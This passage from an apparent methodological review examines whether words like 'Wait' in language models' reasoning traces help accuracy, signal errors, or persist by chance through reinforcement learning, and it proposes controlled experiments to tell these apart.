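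*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a signal of this kind in models' activations. In one small model, a simple classifier given one wrong trace and one correct one would rank the wrong one as more suspect about 95% of the time. The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, and none helped much. Shifting the activations away from the "error" direction gained at most 4 points, and asking the model to try again lowered the score by 3. They compare the signal to a thermometer because it detects errors but doesn't help correct them.

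When the classifier chose among several attempts at the same question, it did about as well as a random choice, so part of its success may have come from recognising hard questions. The experiments also concern a hidden signal rather than a written word. But they show why an experimenter should test separately whether a marker is informative and whether it helps.

### Banning comparable words

Banning markers can lower accuracy by removing the markers or by disturbing the text. Researchers can estimate the effect of the disturbance by banning comparable words in the same way. If banning markers lowers accuracy by 5 points and banning comparable words lowers it by 4, the loss of the markers accounts for about 1 point.

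Yu and colleagues compared banning the markers with banning random words and with banning words about as frequent as the markers. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, pass@1 was lower under either of the other bans than under the ban on markers, by an average of 2.2 points for the random words and 1.3 points for the words of similar frequency.

The comparison lists don't match the markers well enough to support Yu and colleagues' inference that the effect is specific to markers. The marker list consists largely of interjections, pronouns and verbs that can open a sentence, such as "Oh", "we" and "Consider". The comparison lists are mostly adjectives, nouns, determiners and prepositions. For the larger model on GSM8K, the equally frequent words included "total", "each", "left", "less" and "many", which a model needs to restate almost any grade-school word problem. Banning them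 may have lowered accuracy because they are useful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disturbance.

A banned word's position also matters, both in the sentence and in the trace. A word at the start of a sentence can determine what the sentence will do, whereas a noun in the middle usually continues something the model has already begun. *Oops, Wait* found that many uses of "wait" fall near the point where the probability of the answer jumps, so a ban on words spread evenly through the trace would mostly act at less important moments.

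A closer match would be a list of neutral sentence openers, such as "So", "Then" and "Next". The experimenter could choose words that are as frequent as the markers, appear in similar parts of the trace, and produce the same total KL divergence when banned. Even these words contribute something to the reasoning, so it would be safer to use several lists and report how much the results vary.

Control words can also do harm when an experimenter inserts them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* tested different openings for the responses of the OLMo-3-7B base model on MATH-500:

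| Opening supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5% |
| A full stop and paragraph break | 76.6% |
| The same, then "Okay" | 76.9% |
| The same, then a random token | 33.3% to 47.1% |

"Okay" appears to add 30 to 44 points compared with a random token, but 0.3 compared with the paragraph break alone. Neither figure isolates the effect of the word, because random tokens were themselves harmful and the model wrote "Okay" after the paragraph break in 95% of responses anyway. An insertion experiment therefore needs a condition with a neutral word and one with no word, and the experimenter has to check what the model writes when nothing is inserted.

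### Inserting a marker after a correct step

Kou and colleagues ran an insertion experiment with both of these controls. They took 300 partial traces, each ending in a correct step that the model had originally continued from without revising. They inserted a word or phrase after each trace, then sampled four continuations. An automated judge classified whether the next three sentences revised the step. The researchers removed the inserted words before judging to keep the judge blind to the condition.

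The table gives the share of continuations judged to contain a revision, for OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning and at the last RL-Zero checkpoint.

| Inserted text | Base model | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

The gap between "Wait," and "Next," grew from 6.7 to 15.3 points during training. "Hold on," had the same effect as "Wait,", so training did not strengthen an operator specific to "Wait". The effect also existed before reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3 Think, which went through fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning, the gap grew only from 8.4 to 9.1 points.

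The growth in the response to "Wait," under RL-Zero could be due to the source of the partial traces. If they come from the trained model, they are familiar to that model but not to the base model, which may respond less for that reason. To test this with crossed prefixes, the experimenter collects partial traces from both models and has each model continue both sets. If the trained model responds more strongly on both sets, the source of the traces can't explain the difference.

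Kou and colleagues also repeated the experiment with partial traces newly sampled from the base model. The gap was 12.0 points for the base model and 26.3 for the last checkpoint, so its growth does not depend on using text that only the trained model is likely to produce.

### Why the size of the effect is unknown

The judge is the weak point. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training labelled 40 of the continuations without knowing the judge's decisions. Measured against their labels, the judge recognised 26.8% of the real revisions (its sensitivity) and wrongly found a revision in 6.1% of the continuations that had none (a specificity of 93.9%).

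If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the observed difference is

$$D_{\text{observed}}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,D_{\text{true}}$$

The factor here is 0.207, so an observed gap of 15.3 points implies a true gap of about 74. The same correction gives an impossible negative rate for "Next,", because the judge found revisions in only 5.5% of those continuations, below the 6.1% expected from false positives alone. With only 40 labelled continuations, the estimates of the judge's error rates are too rough for this calculation. The gap was 6.2 points with a second judge from a different model family. For these reasons, Kou and colleagues call the size of the effect unidentified.

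They had also planned to measure, without a judge, whether the continuation gave a different value for the quantity in the last step. By this measure, "Wait," had no more effect than "Next,". But another model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the program had flagged, so this null result is also uninformative. They class the insertion test as inconclusive.

Few of the judged revisions can have done much damage. After "Wait,", only 0.3% replaced the correct value with a wrong one. Since every step was correct to begin with, most of the others probably confirmed the value or were mislabeled as revisions by the judge.

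Kou and colleagues also describe a deletion condition but report no result for it. Without that result, we can't tell whether the model needs "Wait," where it does write it, because insertion only shows whether the word can trigger a revision where the model wouldn't have written it. An experimenter could return to the point just before a marker, block the whole family of markers there, and resample. If the model then corrects its mistakes just as often, the word did not cause the corrections.

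### Injecting errors

To test whether a marker is informative, Kou and colleagues gave the model two versions of the same partial trace, one with only correct steps and one with a single arithmetic error. They then recorded whether a marker appeared in the next two sentences.

The hit rate $HR$ is the share of traces with an error that a marker follows. The false-alarm rate $FA$ is the corresponding share for traces without one. Signal detection theory combines them into two numbers:

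$$d'=z(HR)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(HR)+z(FA)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is zero if the marker appears equally often after both. The criterion $c$ measures the overall tendency not to write the marker, and falls as the marker becomes more common after both errors and correct steps.

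| OLMo-3 RL-Zero, "wait" only | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Last checkpoint | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, $z(0.471)=-0.07$ and $z(0.199)=-0.85$, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.77. The change was similar in the main analysis, which counted any revision marker, with $d'$ rising from 0.57 to 1.09 and the criterion falling from 0.11 to −0.24.

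The marker therefore became more common and more informative. Kou and colleagues had registered the prediction, before the main experiments, that its link with errors would weaken, and this result contradicts it. The result also counts against the marker being a pure ritual and fits the honest-report account. It doesn't rule out that the marker is an operator, because a word that the model writes mainly after errors could still cause it to revise.

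The pattern is not general. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 Think, $d'$ went from 0.97 to 0.86 and the criterion rose from −0.20 to −0.05.

Even an informative marker can follow correct steps most of the time. If 10% of steps contained an error, 21% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow one, and 24% at the last checkpoint. Whether the word helps on balance depends on what happens in both cases. Suppose it raises the chance of a correct final answer by 30 points after an error, and lowers it by 2 points after a correct step. With 24% of uses following errors, the average gain is

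$$0.24\times 30-0.76\times 2\approx 5.7\text{ points}$$

An injected error is also text the model did not write, and models often express doubt after edits that contain no mistake. A third version of the trace, with a correct but unfamiliar step in place of the error, would show how much of the hit rate comes from the edit itself. The experimenter could instead collect errors the model made on its own, which would also cover non-arithmetic mistakes.

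Kou and colleagues registered six hypotheses. Three failed, the insertion test was inconclusive, and they did not test the other two. One of the untested hypotheses included the ritual account's most distinctive prediction. If rituals come from noisy credit, training with larger groups of traces should produce fewer of them, because averaging over more traces reduces the noise.

### Planting the marker before training

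Tests on a finished model can't show whether reward put the habit there. For that, the experimenter has to intervene in training.

Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use "Wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to make the word more common, but after 400 steps of GRPO, the model did not use it once in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and average length fell from 2,466 to 767 tokens. A version fine-tuned on only 64 traces also stopped using the word.

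In a matched condition, "Next," replaced "Wait," in the same traces. Reinforcement learning also reduced "Next,", to about 12% of its original rate. Much of the decline in "Wait" therefore did not depend on the word's meaning. The model may have dropped a style that a small amount of fine-tuning had added. But "Next," became nearly five times as common in the runs seeded with "Wait", so training did not discourage every such opener.

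Response length was a confound. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured short responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, the rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 per thousand tokens to less than 0.01. They conclude, using a rule fixed in advance, that reinforcement learning penalised the word itself.

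The longer limit rules out the original one as the main cause, but not every effect of length. More than a fifth of the fine-tuned model's responses still failed to finish. The averages in the paper imply that an unfinished response contained about 47 uses of "wait" and a finished one about 28. Reward could have made the word less common because it accompanied long, unsuccessful responses, even if it didn't cause them. In the same way, reward can make a useless word more common if it accompanies successful responses.

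The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can remove a marker completely within a few hundred steps. Inertia alone therefore does not explain why a marker survives much longer training, as in OLMo-3 RL-Zero.

### One base model, two recipes

OLMo-3's base model had already learned "wait" before reinforcement learning, which makes it a more natural test. The released training recipe made the word more common, while Kou and colleagues' own recipe made it less common. By step 200, the rates were 1.24 and 0.82 times the starting level. The difference remained at step 400 when counting only finished responses, with rates of 1.70 and 0.93 times the starting level.

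They also tried their recipe with a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The final rate was 0.97 times the starting level across all responses and 1.13 times the starting level in finished ones, which they class as undetermined.

The recipes differ in several ways, and each had only one training run. Random drift could make the word more frequent in one run and less frequent in another. The published intervals don't account for this because they cover only variation between sampled responses.

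### Retraining without the word

Another approach is to remove the markers from the training data, so that the model never learns to write them. The retrained model can then write fluently without them, whereas a ban blocks words that a model was trained to use.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from an early version of QwQ-32B. They made several altered versions of the data and trained a separate model on each. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. (For the original model, the paper prints an average of 56.7%, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

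| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Unaltered traces | 66.3% |
| 20% of reasoning keywords removed | 62.3% |
| 50% removed | 65.9% |
| All removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Removing every keyword lowered the score by 3.3 points. That drop may be mostly noise, because removing only 20% of the keywords lowered the score by 4.0 points and removing half lowered it by 0.4. On AIME 2024, keeping all the keywords and removing them all differed by two problems out of 30. Without the keywords, the model kept almost three quarters of the benefit of fine-tuning.

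The model trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model, but was no more accurate. The model trained on traces with shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These models had copied the words without the reasoning that made them useful. Because this fine-tuning did not involve reinforcement learning, the habits are inherited rather than superstitious.

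Retraining shows whether a model can learn to reason without the words, but a model that learned with them may still depend on them. The retrained model may also still re-check its work in other wording, so the experimenter needs to count those re-checks.

Renaming the marker in the training data leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* replaced "okay", which opens many of the reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data, with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model. Starting the response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after training on the original data. Starting the retrained model's response with "Okay" gave 38.3%, perhaps because the word was already associated with reasoning before mid-training.

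A word can therefore affect reasoning because of the text it accompanied in training, regardless of its meaning. The effect also depends on position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% without it. Applying the same method to "Wait" would mean replacing it with an arbitrary word while keeping every re-check. If the new word came to trigger re-checks equally well, that would be strong evidence for an operator.

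### Removing accidental credit

The most direct test of superstition is to train the model so that a marker cannot gain credit by coincidence. One method is to exclude the marker's own tokens from the training update. The *Base Models* study did this with its opening words, which it supplied at the start of every training response.

An experimenter would let the model write "Wait" normally but give the word no direct credit. If it still becomes more common, the cause is probably something else that reward strengthens, such as a way of starting a solution that often leads to "Wait". If it stops becoming more common, direct credit was responsible, but that credit could have come from usefulness or from noise. Repeating the ordinary run can help distinguish these, because a useful word should tend to become more common every time, while noise should make it more common in some runs and less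 common in others.

Branching the trace is more informative. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that returns to a step the model has identified as wrong and samples several continuations from there. It compares the continuations' rewards and assigns credit only to the text after the branch.

An experimenter could branch at places where the model might write "Wait", starting half the continuations with "Wait," and half with "Next,". All of them share the same beginning, so the word can't gain credit from a good start. On average it gains only if the text after it leads to more correct answers. With $G$ continuations of each kind, the estimated benefit at that place is

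$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i^{\text{Wait}}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i^{\text{Next}}$$

where each reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If both kinds succeed half the time and $G=8$, the standard error is 25 percentage points. A single comparison is therefore almost useless, and accidental credit remains possible until the experimenter has averaged over thousands of places. "Next," could also be harmful in itself, so some runs should use another neutral opener.

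### A complete design

One experiment can combine these controls. Its tests on finished models need two models that share a base and often write "wait", such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. OLMo-3-7B suits the training runs because its base model already writes the word and its checkpoints are public.

The main score is pass@1, with an equivalence margin of 2 points. If paired differences vary as estimated earlier for AIME, ten attempts per problem in each condition give a variance of 0.038. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero, with a one-sided error rate of 5%, the number of problems must be

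$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 0.038}{0.02^2}\approx 814$$

The experimenter could use 850 problems published after the models were trained. A separate calibration run would select those with an average accuracy of 20% to 80% across the unrestricted and banned conditions. Every condition would have the same limit of 32,768 tokens, which the experimenter would raise if more than 2% of responses failed to finish for reasons other than loops.

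| Condition | What the experimenter does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Nothing | Baseline |
| Marker ban | Blocks "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and "alternatively" in every spelling | The words |
| Matched ban | Blocks neutral openers with the same frequency, position and KL divergence | Disturbance from a ban |
| Re-check removal | Resamples each re-check, however worded, until the model continues without one | The behaviour |
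| Sham removal | Resamples the same number of ordinary sentences | Disturbance from resampling |
| Insertion | Adds "Wait,", "Hold on,", "Next," or nothing after correct steps and after the model's own errors | Whether the marker causes revision and improves the answer |
| Deletion | Blocks markers only at places where the model wrote one | Whether revision needs the marker |

Each of the first three conditions requires 8,500 responses per model. At 10,000 tokens per response, that is 85 million tokens, and resampling would take considerably more. Human annotators should also label at least 200 passages from each condition to measure how accurately the judge detects re-checks in that condition.

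Researchers must fix the decision rule before the experiment. The result counts as "no loss" if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points, and as "loss" if the interval lies entirely below zero and extends below −2.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The marker ban causes a loss relative to both the unrestricted model and the matched ban | The words are functional |
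| The marker ban causes no loss, but re-check removal causes one relative to both the unrestricted model and sham removal | Re-checking is functional, and the words are replaceable |
| Neither causes a loss, insertion and deletion have no effect on revision, and $d'$ is clearly above zero | The marker is a report |
| Neither causes a loss, but insertion increases revision and deletion reduces it | The marker is an operator that does not improve accuracy |
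| Neither causes a loss, insertion and deletion have no effect on revision, and $d'$ is close to zero | The marker is idle |
| The marker ban and the matched ban cause similar losses | Undecided, because disturbance could explain both |
| An interval needed for the verdict meets neither definition | Undecided until there are more data |

Results for insertion, deletion and $d'$ need their own margins, such as 3 points for revision and 0.2 for $d'$. If the verdicts differ between the two models, each verdict applies only to its own model.

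An idle marker or an unhelpful operator could be inherited or superstitious, and distinguishing the two requires training runs. The experimenter trains five copies of OLMo-3's base model with ordinary GRPO and five with the branching method, then repeats the finished-model tests at several checkpoints. If the direction of change were random, the word's frequency would rise in all five runs of a given method only 3% of the time.

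The habit is superstitious if it doesn't help at any checkpoint and becomes more common in the ordinary runs but not in the branched ones. If it rises in some ordinary runs and falls in others, it is superstitious only in the runs where it rose, and noise is the likely cause. If it never rises above its starting rate, it is inherited. If it helped at an early checkpoint but later stopped helping, it is left over from a functional habit. If it becomes more common in all five branched runs but no checkpoint shows a benefit, the result is inconclusive, because the word may help by less than 2 points.
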